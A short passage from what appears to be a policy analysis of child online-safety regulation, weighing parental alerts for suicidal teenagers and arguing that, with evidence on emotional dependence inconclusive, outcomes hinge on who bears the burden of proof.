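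Such evidence would not be enough to settle questions such as whether companies should send parental alerts. If a study found that alerts got help to most suicidal teenagers but also revealed to some hostile parents that their child was gay, the Molly Rose Foundation and the Open Rights Group could accept the findings and still disagree about sending the alerts.

Under the April principles, a company would have to show that its service is safe before it can reach children. Civil-liberties campaigners would usually expect the government to show that a restriction is necessary before imposing it. While the evidence on emotional dependence remains inconclusive, neither side can prove its case, so the result depends largely on which side bears the legal burden of proof.
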